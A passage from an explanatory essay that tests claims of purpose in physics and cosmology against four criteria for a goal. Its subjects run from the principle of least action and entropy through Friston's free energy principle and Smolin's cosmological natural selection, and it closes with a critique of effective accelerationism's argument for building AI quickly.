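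The table compares only one family of paths, but the agreement is general. Divide the flight into very short steps of length τ, and let *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ be three successive heights. If the action is as small as possible, a tiny change to *y*₂ alone can't reduce it, so the rate at which the action changes with *y*₂ must be zero:

*m*(*y*₂ − *y*₁)/τ − *m*(*y*₃ − *y*₂)/τ − *mg*τ = 0

The first two terms are the mass times the speed before and after the middle point, so the equation means that the upward speed falls by *g*τ in each step. This is Newton's law for the ball. When we compare whole paths, we apply this law at every moment at once.

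### Signs of purpose

In 1662 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat showed that the bending of light follows if light takes the quickest path. Light is slower in water than in air, so the quickest path is longer in the air and shorter in the water than a straight line would be. A lifeguard takes a similar path to a swimmer by running along the beach before diving in, but a lifeguard can plan the route. The physicist Richard Feynman asked how light could find the quickest path, and whether it smells the nearby ones to compare them.

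The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought such laws showed that physics has room for purposes. *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics* (McDonough, 2009) explains his version, in which light takes the "most determined" path. This is the path whose length, multiplied by the resistance of the material, gives a lower or higher value than neighbouring paths do. Leibniz believed that God had chosen the laws of nature for their wisdom. He also thought that physicists could make discoveries by asking what end a process serves, even though every event also has a mechanical explanation.

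Pierre Maupertuis, another French mathematician, went further in 1744, claiming that the Creator had given nature the goal of using as little action as possible. He defined action as mass times speed times distance, which differs from the modern definition, and called it "the true expense of Nature". Leonhard Euler, a leading mathematician of the century, had found an equivalent principle himself and supported Maupertuis.

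### When the action isn't least

Critics soon pointed out that light sometimes takes the longest path. For example, suppose two points lie inside a circular mirror with a radius of 1 metre, on opposite sides of the centre and each 0.75 metres from it. Light from one point can reach the other by bouncing off the mirror halfway between them, along a path 2.5 metres long. If it bounced 30 degrees further round, the path would be 2.42 metres. Leibniz's principle covers this case because it allows maximum values, but Maupertuis's doesn't.

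The modern action has the same problem. *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action* (2021) proves that an oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, is certain to take the path of least action only if we follow it for less than half a period. Suppose a 1 kg weight takes 1 second for half a period. We can compare its true motion with two altered versions that start and finish in the same places. One adds a smooth bulge of 10 cm to one side, and the other adds a bulge to one side and then an equal bulge to the other. The table gives the change in the action, in joule-seconds:

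| Time followed | One bulge | Two opposite bulges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | +0.037 | +0.185 |
| 1.5 seconds | −0.021 | +0.029 |

Over half a second, a single bulge in the weight's path raises the action, and so do two opposite bulges. Over a second and a half, a single bulge lowers the action but two opposite bulges raise it, so the weight's path has neither the least action nor the most. Mathematicians call this a saddle point. It is like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point along the ridge but the highest point on the road across it. In every case the action is stationary, which means that a very small change to the path barely changes the action.

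Routes on a globe behave similarly. As *The Least-Action Principle* explains, all the great circles from one point meet again at the opposite point, and a great-circle route that goes beyond it is longer than some nearby routes. An oscillator's swings from one starting position also meet again, after half a period. According to *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022), in systems that conserve energy, the action along a path is generally a minimum until such a meeting point and a saddle point afterwards.

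For the weight on the spring, every short enough stretch of the path still has the least action, which someone could cite to defend the view that nature minimises action. But the shorter the stretch, the less there is to foresee, and over very short stretches the principle of least action is equivalent to Newton's law.

Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that Maupertuis's idea failed because nobody could express it in consistent mathematics. It required that action be a resource nature spends, that nature always spend as little of it as possible, and that this rule cover every physical process. Veldman thinks the mirror alone didn't defeat the idea, since Maupertuis could have said, for example, that nature minimises the action whenever a minimum exists.

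Each requirement raised a problem. Euler found that changing the sign of the action made no difference to the mathematics, so the mathematics could not distinguish spending from receiving. Maupertuis's action can also be written as *mv*² added up over time, because distance is speed multiplied by time. Leibniz had held that the total of *mv*² never changes, so critics asked whether nature was saving this quantity or merely keeping it constant.

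The rule also didn't fit every process. A balanced lever doesn't move, so its action is zero whatever the weights are, and in a collision we want to know the speeds afterwards, not the path. Maupertuis wrote a separate version of the principle for each case. Euler tried to prove that the versions for rest and motion were equivalent, but one step assumed that nature intends to be sparing, and the result had the wrong sign. He then wrote that the difference between a maximum and a minimum is "of no consequence in Nature itself", which abandoned the assumption he had just relied on. Veldman notes that Euler stopped defending the idea after 1753.

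This is a convincing case against Maupertuis, but Leibniz's view doesn't require nature to save anything.

### A thinner kind of purpose

McDonough thinks philosophers have dismissed Leibniz too quickly. On his reading, a purpose requires neither a mind nor any benefit to the thing that has it. Behaviour has a purpose if we can explain it by its outcome and if it changes with circumstances in the way needed to bring that outcome about. A bear that swats at a beehive to get honey would go round a fence to reach the hive. Similarly, if we bend the mirror or replace the air with water, the light takes a different path, but still the most determined one.

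McDonough tests this on an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. A lake fills a crater, with lilies growing just above the water and shellfish living just below it. In wet years the lake spreads and more water evaporates, so the lilies don't drown. In dry years it shrinks and less evaporates, so the shellfish stay covered. The lake would do the same if all the wildlife died, even though it seems to protect them. McDonough contrasts this with a hanging chain. If we replace some of its links with heavier ones, the chain changes shape, and its centre of gravity is again as low as possible.

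The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that purposes of this kind would be everywhere, since even a ball in a bowl returns to the bottom. McDonough replies that Leibniz would have welcomed this, because he expected every event to have both a mechanical explanation and an explanation in terms of purpose. This position is consistent, but if everything has a purpose in this sense, finding one in the laws of physics gives us no reason to think the universe is solving a problem.

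The behaviour is also less responsive than it looks. If a gust of wind hits a ball in flight, the ball lands somewhere else rather than steering back to where it would have landed, and we apply the principle again with a new end point. Glick makes the related point that both the start and the end of the path are premises of the calculation. Light isn't trying to reach the end point, and a path with stationary action isn't the best one in any obvious sense.

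However, Glick doesn't think that the agreement with Newton's laws makes the principle unimportant. Einstein's theory of relativity replaced Newton's laws, but a version of the principle survived. That would be a puzzling coincidence if the principle were only a by-product of particular laws. He suggests treating it as a constraint on what the laws can be, like the conservation of energy. The principle would then explain things without appealing to earlier causes or to goals in the usual sense.

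Some philosophers think quantum theory removes the puzzle. In Feynman's version, every possible path contributes an arrow whose angle is the path's action divided by a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For most paths of a ball, a tiny change in the path spins the arrow many times, so the arrows of neighbouring paths cancel. Near a path with stationary action, the arrows point the same way and add up. Glick objects that the arrows are not ordinary waves in space, so this isn't a straightforward mechanical explanation. Feynman's version still explains why the action is stationary and not always least, which the idea that nature economises would not.

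The principle passes the first of the four tests for a goal, because we can define the action before the ball moves. It fails the second because of the gust of wind. The third test doesn't favour the principle over Newton's law, since both make the same predictions. The principle fails the fourth because no path is worse for the ball than any other.

The third test also answers the reader's puzzle. Yudkowsky can predict that his friend will drive him to the airport, but not which turns the friend will take. To calculate a planet's path from the action, we have to supply the destination ourselves, while Newton's laws predict the whole path. The planet gets an infinite score only if we compare it with an imaginary planet that could have gone anywhere.

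### Disorder as a destination

The second law of thermodynamics looks more like a goal because it gives the world a direction. Entropy measures how many arrangements of a system's small parts are compatible with its overall state. Under the second law, the entropy of a closed system almost never falls.

If a box holds 100 gas molecules, only one arrangement puts all of them in the left half, whereas about 10²⁹ put 50 in each half. If the molecules start on the left and move at random, they will soon spread out almost evenly. On a larger scale, the universe seems to be heading for a state in which matter and energy are spread out and nothing more happens.

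Flint concludes that this makes the universe at most an extremely weak optimising system, with maximum entropy as its target. He argues that the target is hardly smaller than the set of possible starting states, because almost all possible states are already close to maximum entropy. Stars and galaxies are among the very rare exceptions. In the box, about 96% of the arrangements have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left, so reaching that range scores about 0.05 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. With 10,000 molecules, more than 99.99% of the arrangements have between 48% and 52% of the molecules on the left.

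One reader objected that a cooling metal bar then seems to be a strong optimiser. Its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if someone heats one end. If we describe the bar as ten sections, each at one of 100 temperatures, only one pattern in 10¹⁸ has the same temperature throughout, so the bar scores about 60 bits by reaching it. If we instead describe it by the positions and speeds of its atoms, almost every arrangement with that much energy has a nearly even temperature, so the score is close to zero.

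Flint could insist on describing systems by their atoms, since he wants to analyse physical systems and not abstractions. But then a mushroom growing in a closed box would also fail to qualify. If we instead count only the variables we care about, the bar qualifies. So the universe's low score depends partly on how we choose to describe it.

A bar whose temperature evens out meets two of the four tests for optimisation. We can state its end state in advance, and it recovers from disturbances. It doesn't meet the other two, because an uneven bar hasn't failed at anything, and the goal "become even" predicts less than counting arrangements does. In a very small system, entropy sometimes falls for a moment, and physicists can calculate how often, whereas something that aimed at disorder would have no reason to go backwards.

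The second law also determines the direction of change but not how fast it happens. A tank of petrol would produce a lot of entropy if it burned, but it can sit in a garage for years. People who think the law requires us to use energy faster, and who sometimes draw moral conclusions from it, therefore need some further principle.

### Dissipative adaptation

The American physicist Jeremy England has proposed a theory of when a flow of energy makes matter more organised. His starting point is a known result about systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. For any detailed sequence of molecular movements,

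probability of the sequence ÷ probability of its exact reverse = *e*<sup>heat released ÷ *kT*</sup>

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A change that releases 10*kT* of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. In 2013 England used this to derive a minimum for the entropy that anything must produce when it copies itself. The minimum is higher for things that copy themselves quickly and rarely fall apart, such as bacteria.

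His broader idea, dissipative adaptation, concerns matter with an outside source of energy, such as light or vibration. The energy can push a clump of molecules over a barrier into a new shape. If the clump then loses that energy as heat, it can't easily go back. After many such steps, it may have a shape that seems designed to absorb energy from that source, although nothing selected it for doing so.

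In England's mathematics, the chance of matter ending up in one shape rather than another depends on how much energy it absorbs on the way, how much energy each shape stores, and how easy each shape is to reach. Either of the last two can outweigh the first, so the mathematics doesn't imply that matter always comes to absorb or disperse more energy.

England and his colleagues have tested the idea mainly in simulations. In a 2017 simulation, networks of chemicals with randomly chosen reactions sometimes settled into rare mixtures that drew unusually strongly on the available energy. In another, particles joined by springs tended to form structures that vibrated in time with an outside force. In a 2021 experiment, small robots with flapping arms tended to settle into arrangements where their pushes caused less random motion. These results are good evidence that a supply of energy can produce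 order without natural selection, but nobody has shown that life began this way.

The goal "absorb as much energy as possible" passes the first test because we can state it in advance, but driven matter doesn't reliably absorb as much as it can. The second test has no general answer, since some structures recover when disturbed and others don't. The goal fails the third test because we need the other terms to predict what will happen. It also fails the fourth, since a clump that stops absorbing light is no worse off.

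### The free energy principle

Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, has proposed a principle that he applies to cells, brains and much else. It uses a quantity called surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of what a creature senses, according to a model of its world. Variational free energy (which is not the free energy of chemistry) adds a penalty for inaccurate beliefs:

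free energy = surprise + distance between the creature's beliefs and the best ones

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Wentworth also uses. Suppose a cat thinks there is a 50% chance of a mouse in the grass. It would hear a rustle 80% of the time with a mouse there and 20% of the time without one, so the overall chance of a rustle is 50% and hearing one has a surprise of 1 bit. By Bayes' rule, the cat should now be 80% sure of a mouse. Its free energy is 1.32 bits if it stays at 50% and falls to 1 bit if it moves to 80%. The cat can also act to make its future sensations less surprising. For example, if its model gives a high probability to feeling warm, it can move into the sun.

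Friston derives the free energy principle from a persisting thing with a boundary, such as a cell with its membrane. The inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary. If the thing persists, it spends most of its time in a limited range of states. Those are the probable states for a thing of that kind, so its average surprise stays low. With further assumptions, he argues that the inside will behave as if it held beliefs about the outside, and that the whole thing will behave as if it minimised free energy.

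Researchers can test particular models based on the free energy principle. In 2023 Takuya Isomura, Friston and two colleagues gave rat neurons in a dish electrical signals that mixed two hidden sources. The neurons learned to respond to the separate sources. The researchers fitted a model that minimised free energy to the neurons' early activity, and it predicted how their responses would change. The result supports that model of those neurons but doesn't test the general principle, which Friston compares to the principle of stationary action and says can't be falsified.

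Critics complain that the principle fits anything that persists and so explains very little. Even a stone has low surprise, because it spends its time in a limited range of states. Some ask why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark, silent room. Friston answers that its model leads it to expect food and movement, so the room would soon become surprising. This is reasonable if we can work out what the creature expects before we see what it does. If we infer the expectations from its behaviour, we could explain staying in the room just as easily, much as we can make a rock a maximiser by choosing the right function.

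Other critics think the principle covers too little. In 2021 Martin Biehl and colleagues found counterexamples to some of its mathematical steps, and in 2022 Miguel Aguilera and colleagues argued that its assumptions hold only for a narrow class of systems. Both groups of critics could be right, because the claim that persisting things stay in their usual states is nearly empty, while the claim that their internal states form beliefs needs strong assumptions.

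How well the principle does on the four tests depends on what we apply it to. If we specify in advance that a person's body should stay near 37 degrees, we have an independent goal. Shivering and sweating compensate for changes in the weather, and the goal connects them with putting on a coat, which no single mechanism does. A person who gets too cold dies. A stone that keeps its shape because it is hard passes none of these tests, although under the principle it too keeps its surprise low. We need biology to explain why cold is bad for the person but not for the stone.

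## Whether the history of the universe has a goal

A heart can be defective because selection shaped hearts for pumping. Stars don't seem to have been shaped by a similar process, but the American physicist Lee Smolin proposed in 1992 that they were. According to his theory, cosmological natural selection, every black hole produces a new universe whose physical constants differ slightly from its parent's. Constants are numbers, such as the masses of particles, that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from a more basic theory. Universes whose constants lead to more black holes have more descendants, so after many generations most universes should have constants that produce many black holes.

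### Universes with offspring

Gardner and Conlon (2013), in *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe*, state the theory in the mathematics that biologists use for organisms. They apply the Price equation, with black holes in place of offspring. Suppose there are three universes, and that daughters inherit a certain constant exactly:

| Constant | Black holes | Daughter universes |
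|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | one, with the value 2 |
| 3 | 5 | five, with the value 3 |

The constant and the number of black holes both average 2. The average of their product is 17/3, so the covariance is 17/3 − 4 = 5/3. Dividing this by the average number of black holes gives a rise of 0.83, so the constant averages 2.83 in the next generation. If the constant were on average 0.1 lower in daughter universes than in their parents, the rise would be 0.73.

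The average number of black holes also rises, from 2 to 4.33, and with perfect inheritance it could never fall. Each universe has only one parent, so mating can't break up good combinations of constants. Unlike defectors, which gain offspring at the expense of cooperators, no universe makes black holes at another's expense. If universes reproduce this way, selection among them comes closer to maximising something than natural selection does on Earth.

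Gardner and Conlon write the purpose of a universe as an optimisation problem:

choose *t* to make *B*(*t*) as large as possible

Here *t* is the universe's list of constants and *B*(*t*) is the number of black holes it makes. They then prove six links between this problem and the Price equation, which are the same as Grafen's links for finches if we count his statements about scope and potential for selection separately. Suppose the constant can only be 1, 2 or 3, with the results in the table. If every universe has the value 2, there is no scope for selection, because they all make the same number of black holes. But there is potential for selection, because a universe with the value 3 would spread. If one universe in ten had the value 3, it would produce 5 of the next 14 daughters, so the share of universes with that value would grow from 10% to 36%.

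In this mathematics, a universe can have a purpose without being optimal. A universe with the value 2 has the same objective as one with the value 3 but achieves less of it, much as a blunt knife is still for cutting. These links, like Grafen's, don't show that selection makes any progress, and Gardner and Conlon don't claim that it has been important in the history of universes.

If our universe is a product of natural selection, a selected-effect theory of function would apply to stars as it does to hearts. The function of stars would be to make black holes, since earlier universes with such stars left more descendants. Life would be a by-product, like the thumping noise of the heart. Smolin explains this by-product by noting that the massive stars that become black holes form in clouds of gas, which cool mainly through radiation from carbon monoxide, so constants that are good for black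 holes also produce carbon and oxygen. This overlap isn't guaranteed, however, and *Extending cosmological natural selection* points out that if the best constants for black holes ruled out life, universes could still evolve by selection, but ones with life would not come to dominate.

The theory's assumptions are much less secure than its mathematics. Darwin started from facts that nobody doubted, such as that offspring resemble their parents, but Gardner and Conlon say there is no evidence that other universes exist or that universes inherit constants. Physicists know of no mechanism that would change the constants slightly inside a black hole, and a new universe might have entirely different forces. A black hole's entropy seems too small to contain a whole universe. Even the idea of a generation is unclear, because separate universes have no common time. Scientific American's enthusiastic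 essay *The Logic and Beauty of Cosmological Natural Selection* concedes that there is no direct evidence that universes reproduce. It replies that rival theories of the universe's origin lack direct evidence too, which is a fair reason not to single this theory out but doesn't give us a reason to believe it.

### Heavy neutron stars and other tests

We can test part of the theory in our own universe. In *The status of cosmological natural selection*, Smolin (2008) predicts that almost any small change in the constants would reduce the number of black holes or leave it the same. He claims only a local optimum, since nobody knows enough about the possible laws to identify a global one. Ruediger Vaas's critical review, *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, reports Smolin's claim that eight known changes would lead to fewer black holes and none would clearly lead to more.

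The most precise test concerns neutron stars. A massive star that collapses leaves a neutron star if the remnant is light enough and a black hole if it is heavier. If the maximum mass of a neutron star were lower, more black holes would form. That maximum depends on the mass of a particle called the strange quark, which Smolin thinks could change without much effect on how stars form. If so, selection should have pushed the maximum as low as it can go, which he put at about 1.6 times the mass of the Sun.

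Brown, Lee and Rho (2008), in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, wrote that a neutron star of about two solar masses or more would put the theory in serious doubt or simply falsify it. Romani, Beleznay and colleagues (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, have since measured the mass of such a star as 2.35 ± 0.11 solar masses. This is nearly seven standard errors above Smolin's limit of 1.6, so that prediction has failed. A defender could still point out that Smolin (1997), in *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories*, said that a mass above 2.5 would "cleanly refute" the theory, and this star is below that.

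In *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, Bramante and Raj (2024) want to keep a version of the theory, but they admit that someone who took Smolin's tests at face value could call it falsified. They also doubt another of his predictions, that few stars formed early on, because the James Webb Space Telescope has detected bright galaxies unexpectedly early in the universe's history.

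Bramante and Raj defend the theory by arguing that changing one constant at a time is a poor test. When experimenters added eggs to some kestrels' nests and took eggs from others, both groups of kestrels ended up with fewer grandchildren. So a universe with more black holes might also have fewer descendants in the long run. The comparison is weak, because kestrel chicks share a limited supply of food and nobody has suggested what daughter universes would share. Bramante and Raj add that a change which produces more black holes now could leave the constants at values where later changes do great harm. This is possible, but then finding a better set of constants nearby would no longer count against the theory, which Smolin had valued because it could be refuted in that way.

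They propose a different test, based on certain kinds of dark matter that would slowly collect inside white dwarfs, the remains of small stars, and turn them into black holes over about 100 trillion years. More than three quarters of the ordinary matter in galaxies would then end up in black holes, compared with about 1% in Smolin's version. Experiments could detect dark matter of this kind. That would show that our universe will make a lot of black holes, but we still wouldn't know whether black holes make universes.

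Vilenkin, in *On cosmic natural selection*, argues that a larger cosmological constant (the energy of empty space) would produce more black holes. Quantum theory suggests that black holes occasionally appear by chance in an empty, expanding universe, at a rate of roughly

*e*<sup>−*M* ÷ *T*</sup>

where *M* is the black hole's mass and *T* is a temperature proportional to the square root of the constant. In our universe the rate is below *e* to the power of −10⁶¹. But if the universe expands for ever, there will still be infinitely many of these black holes, far more than stars can make. Doubling the constant would raise *T* by 41% and change the exponent to about −0.7 × 10⁶¹, an enormous increase in the rate. Selection should therefore have made the constant large, and ours is tiny.

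Smolin answers that nobody should extend present physics over such vast spans of time, and that the same reasoning implies that most observers are brains that came together by chance in empty space. It is therefore reasonable to distrust Vilenkin's argument, but the theory still has no agreed way of counting offspring. Vilenkin has to compare rates because the totals are all infinite. In *Cosmic Natural Selection*, the physicist Leonard Susskind asks whether two black holes that merge count as one or two, and whether one huge black hole might have more offspring than 10²² ordinary ones. Until somebody answers such questions, *B*(*t*) is not well defined.

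*How greedy is the Universe?* (2026) compares the early growth of black holes with an estimate of the most that physics would have allowed. The actual growth was a small fraction of that estimate, which suggests that any selection for black holes has been inefficient or tightly constrained.

### Observers, chance and design

Smolin wanted to explain why the constants seem fine-tuned, meaning that they lie in the narrow ranges that allow stars and chemistry. For example, a neutron is about 0.1% heavier than a proton. If the difference were reversed, protons would decay into neutrons and there would be no stable hydrogen. Some physicists, such as Victor Stenger, have disputed that the ranges are so narrow. If they are, there are several possible explanations besides Smolin's.

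One is observer selection: nobody can observe a universe that has no observers in it. If there are enormous numbers of universes with different constants, a few will permit life, and we could only be in one of those. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg used this idea to argue that the cosmological constant couldn't be much larger than a certain value, because matter would otherwise have spread out too fast to form galaxies. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) recounts that he soon added that the constant need not be exactly zero. In 1998 astronomers found evidence that it isn't zero.

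This was an impressive but imprecise success. Bramante and Raj note that the most likely value in Weinberg's approach is about a thousand times the observed one. A 2007 proposal comes much closer by giving more weight to universes that produce more entropy, but its inventors already knew the observed value. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* calculates that stars form most efficiently when the constant is between about a hundredth of its observed value and the observed value itself, which puts our universe at the edge of the range. We can't turn this into a probability because nobody knows how common each value is among universes.

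Observer selection explains much less if there is only one universe. The philosopher John Leslie compared this case to surviving a firing squad because all fifty marksmen missed. You had to survive to wonder about it, but you would still want to know why they missed. Gardner and Conlon similarly compare observer selection to the French naturalist Georges Cuvier's explanation of adaptation, that badly built animals would have died before anyone saw them. This is true, but it doesn't explain where the well-built animals came from, as Darwin later did.

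Another possibility is that the constants have no explanation and we were lucky. People who object that this is absurdly improbable would need to know what values the constants could have had, just as we need to know that a die has six sides to calculate the probability of a six. Nobody knows that, or whether the constants could have differed at all. If a constant could be any positive number, and ranges of equal size were equally likely, every finite range would have a probability of zero. A universe with life would then count as miraculously lucky even if a huge finite range of values allowed life.

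The remaining explanation is that somebody designed the universe. If the designer wanted life, it is unsurprising that the constants permit it, but people usually infer what the designer wanted from the fact that life exists. The same constants permit black holes, carbon dioxide and a lot of empty space. We could explain any of these equally well by supposing that the designer wanted it, so we can't tell from fine-tuning alone whether the universe is for life or for one of them.

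### A law of increasing function

Some scientists see a direction in what has happened since the constants were fixed. The early universe contained little besides hydrogen and helium. Stars then made heavier elements, planets made minerals from them, and at least one planet produced life. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, by Wong, Cleland and colleagues including the mineralogist Robert Hazen (2023), proposes that a single law covers all of these: a system's functional information increases when many configurations of the system undergo selection for some function.

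Functional information has the same formula as Yudkowsky's optimisation power, so each extra bit halves the share of configurations that work at least as well. Suppose the configurations are ten-unit strands of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA), and the function is to bind to a certain molecule. Each unit can be one of four kinds, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strands. If 1,024 of them bind at least as well as a given strand, that strand has 10 bits of functional information. If one strand binds better than all the others, it has 20 bits.

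"Function" has a very broad meaning here. Wong and colleagues describe three sources of selection:

- Static persistence: things last if they don't easily turn into something more stable. Diamonds formed deep in the Earth can survive at the surface for this reason.
- Dynamic persistence: processes last if their effects keep them going. A fire heats nearby wood until it burns too.
- Novelty: there is selection for systems that can keep inventing new functions, as living things do.

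A mineral's function can therefore be simply to remain stable. A candle flame would also have functions, although it has none under selected-effect theory. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases*, which applies the proposal to disease, warns that the word "function" may mislead. A tumour that becomes resistant to every drug has gained functional information, but nobody would call this progress.

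Good evidence supports the law in particular cases. The biologist Jack Szostak, who introduced functional information in 2003, selected RNA strands for binding to a target, mutated the best and repeated the process. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) reports that the functional information of the best strands approached the theoretical maximum. Minerals have also become more varied, from about 20 kinds in the oldest dust to more than 5,900 on Earth today.

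However, part of the law follows from its definitions. If selection keeps the strands that bind best, and better binders are rarer, functional information has to rise. The substantial claim is that such selection is widespread and keeps finding new configurations. The astrobiologist Sara Walker doubts that anyone could test this objectively. Hazen admits that functional information can't be calculated for most objects, including a single cell, but says that we navigate spacecraft among the asteroids without being able to calculate their exact motions either. The comparison isn't very convincing, because we can approximate those motions from known equations, whereas nobody has a list of the alternatives to a cell from which to make even a rough estimate.

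The amount of functional information also depends on which function we choose. When fish in a dark cave lose their eyes, their functional information for seeing falls, while their functional information for living in caves may rise. Wong and colleagues reply that scientists can specify the function and the environment objectively. They can do this for each function, but it doesn't give us a single total that rises throughout the history of the universe.

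Root-Bernstein (2024) rejects the law in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) answer in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that complexity can grow while simple things remain everywhere. That seems right, but Gould's argument about life applies here too, since a universe that starts out simple can hardly become simpler.

Even if the law is correct, it doesn't describe a goal. The increase stops when selection stops, such as when a planet freezes. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who supports the work, argues that evolution keeps producing new uses for existing things, and that nobody could have listed those uses in advance. Feathers, for example, first kept animals warm and later helped them fly. If he is right, the process is open-ended, and we can't state beforehand where it will lead.

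### Laws that learn

Other physicists suggest that the universe learned its laws. Smolin's *Temporal naturalism* (2013) gives one motive for this idea. Physicists normally start with laws and initial conditions and work out what follows, so they can't explain why we have these laws. If laws change over time, their history might explain them, as an animal's ancestry explains its body.

In *The Autodidactic Universe* (2021), Alexander, Cunningham, Smolin and colleagues work with matrix models, theories whose basic quantities are tables of numbers. They match each solution of such a theory to a run of a neural network. They propose that if the network can learn without a teacher, so can the corresponding physical system. They also suggest several ways a universe might explore possible laws, including one based on reinforcement learning.

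But two systems can follow the same equation and differ in other ways. Imagine a bead sinking slowly through honey in a bowl whose height at position *w* is (*w* − 3)². The bead's speed is proportional to the slope, so it moves towards 3 just as the toy network does under gradient descent. We say that a real network learns because its loss measures errors about something outside the network, such as photographs of dogs, and its final weights contain information about dogs. The bead reaches the bottom of the bowl without learning about anything.

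To show that the universe learns, someone would have to say what its laws contain information about and what would count as learning the wrong laws. Alexander and colleagues could reply that unsupervised networks aren't given the right answers either, but those networks still find patterns in data that somebody gives them. The mathematical match is worth studying because it could lead to a theory of where laws come from, but it doesn't establish that the universe has an objective.

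Vanchurin, who also treats evolution as learning, suggests in *The World as a Neural Network* (2020) that the universe is a neural network at the most fundamental level. In his model, slowly changing quantities act like the network's weights, and quickly changing ones act like the activity of its neurons. Under certain assumptions, he derives equations for the weights that resemble those of quantum mechanics when the network is near equilibrium and those of classical mechanics when it is further away.

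The result is less surprising than it sounds, since neural networks can imitate a huge variety of systems. A computer can also simulate the weather, but this doesn't show that the weather is a computer. To support his claim, Vanchurin would need a prediction that differs from those of ordinary physics. Even then, a network that minimises a loss would give us as-if optimisation, and we would still have to ask whether a high loss is bad for the universe.

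### Philosophers' arguments for cosmic purpose

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who is an atheist, argues in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012) that purpose may be part of nature. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Consciousness, reason and moral value are real, and physics can't fully account for them.
2. An adequate theory of the world should make their appearance unsurprising.
3. Physical laws and natural selection don't make it unsurprising.
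4. We should look for an explanation within nature and not appeal to a designer outside it.
5. So we should take seriously the idea that some laws of nature favour paths that lead to conscious life.

Many philosophers think that science will eventually explain consciousness in physical terms. But even if it can't, there may be extra laws that link brain states to experiences, as the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed. Natural selection would then explain why brains exist, the extra laws would explain why they are conscious, and neither explanation would require the universe to have a goal.

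It is also doubtful that the appearance of mind has to be unsurprising. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that something can be both remarkable and improbable. Your existence depended on a long series of unlikely meetings between your ancestors, but that doesn't mean nature favoured you. Nagel would reply that consciousness and reason are too important to be accidents, but their importance to us isn't evidence about how likely they were.

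Nagel gives no estimate of how likely conscious life was without laws of the kind he proposes. If those laws exist, they should have some detectable effect, such as mutations for larger brains occurring more often than chemistry predicts. Biologists haven't found this. Most lineages have never produced anything like human reason, and many have lasted for billions of years without it. Nagel presents the idea as speculation and doesn't claim to have worked out such laws.

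Philip Goff, a British philosopher, relies more on physics in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). He argues that the fine-tuning of the constants is very unlikely if they have no purpose and much more likely if they exist because they allow something valuable. We can put this in terms of Bayes' rule. Suppose we start by giving cosmic purpose a probability of 1%, and think that constants suitable for life have a 50% chance if there is a purpose and a one-in-a-million chance if there isn't. Then

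P(purpose | suitable constants) = (0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 99.98%

If the chance without a purpose is instead one in ten, the answer is about 5%. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on that chance, which nobody knows how to calculate.

Goff also has to rule out observer selection among many universes. He thinks this explanation rests on a known fallacy. Suppose you walk into a casino and first see somebody roll a double six. That isn't evidence that many other people are rolling dice in the building, because their rolls wouldn't make this one any more likely to succeed. In the same way, other universes wouldn't make ours more likely to have the right constants. His opponents answer that our situation is more like a casino where the doorman lets you in only when somebody has rolled a double six. You are then more likely to get in if many people are rolling,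 so being inside is evidence that many are. Which version fits depends on whether you could have existed only in this universe, and philosophers haven't agreed on that.

Goff then rejects the traditional God, because a perfectly good and all-powerful being wouldn't create life through a process with as much suffering as natural selection. He considers a designer with limited powers, laws that aim at ends, and the view that the universe itself has a mind, which chose the constants in its first moments. These options avoid the problem of suffering, but they make it harder to say what we should expect to observe. For example, a universe that can choose its constants for the sake of life but can't prevent disease has exactly the limits needed to fit the facts.

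Goff's best reply to the objection that the purpose of the constants could equally be to produce black holes is that life has value and black holes don't. This gives him a reason, independent of what happened, to expect a universe with a purpose to contain life. But the reply assumes that value existed before anyone was there to value anything, and that it somehow affected the constants. A reader who already accepts these assumptions may find Goff's argument fairly strong, but the fine-tuning doesn't establish them.

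### From a tendency to a duty

Effective accelerationists assume less than Goff, since they don't claim that the universe has a mind or selected the constants. They start from the thermodynamic tendency described in the notes of Beff Jezos, whom Forbes identified in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. On their view, advanced AI would capture and disperse energy more effectively than anything before it, so promoting the tendency means building AI as fast as we can.

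Neither England's mathematics nor the second law establishes such a tendency in general. Even if it exists, we still need a reason to promote it.

The universe has many tendencies that nobody thinks we should promote. Iron rusts, bodies age, and populations of cooperators can give way to defectors. Burning down a forest disperses its energy much faster than letting it grow. If Smolin's theory were true, the universe would even have a purpose in a fairly precise sense, but we wouldn't conclude that we should help stars collapse. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining how. To justify that step, an accelerationist has to add the moral claim that what the universe tends towards is good, which no measurement of energy could establish.

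The claim is also a poor basis for advice. Nobody needs to promote the tendency if it is inevitable, and if people can slow it down, doing so is as compatible with physics as speeding it up. For example, a regulator who delays an AI system still disperses energy and obeys the second law of thermodynamics.

Effective accelerationists' best answer is that they are giving advice about survival, not deriving morality from physics. Groups that capture more energy grow, and groups that choose to stop growing lose ground to them, so anyone who wants their values to have a future must keep up. They can add that growth has made most people's lives longer and more comfortable, so the tendency happens to lead towards things we already care about.

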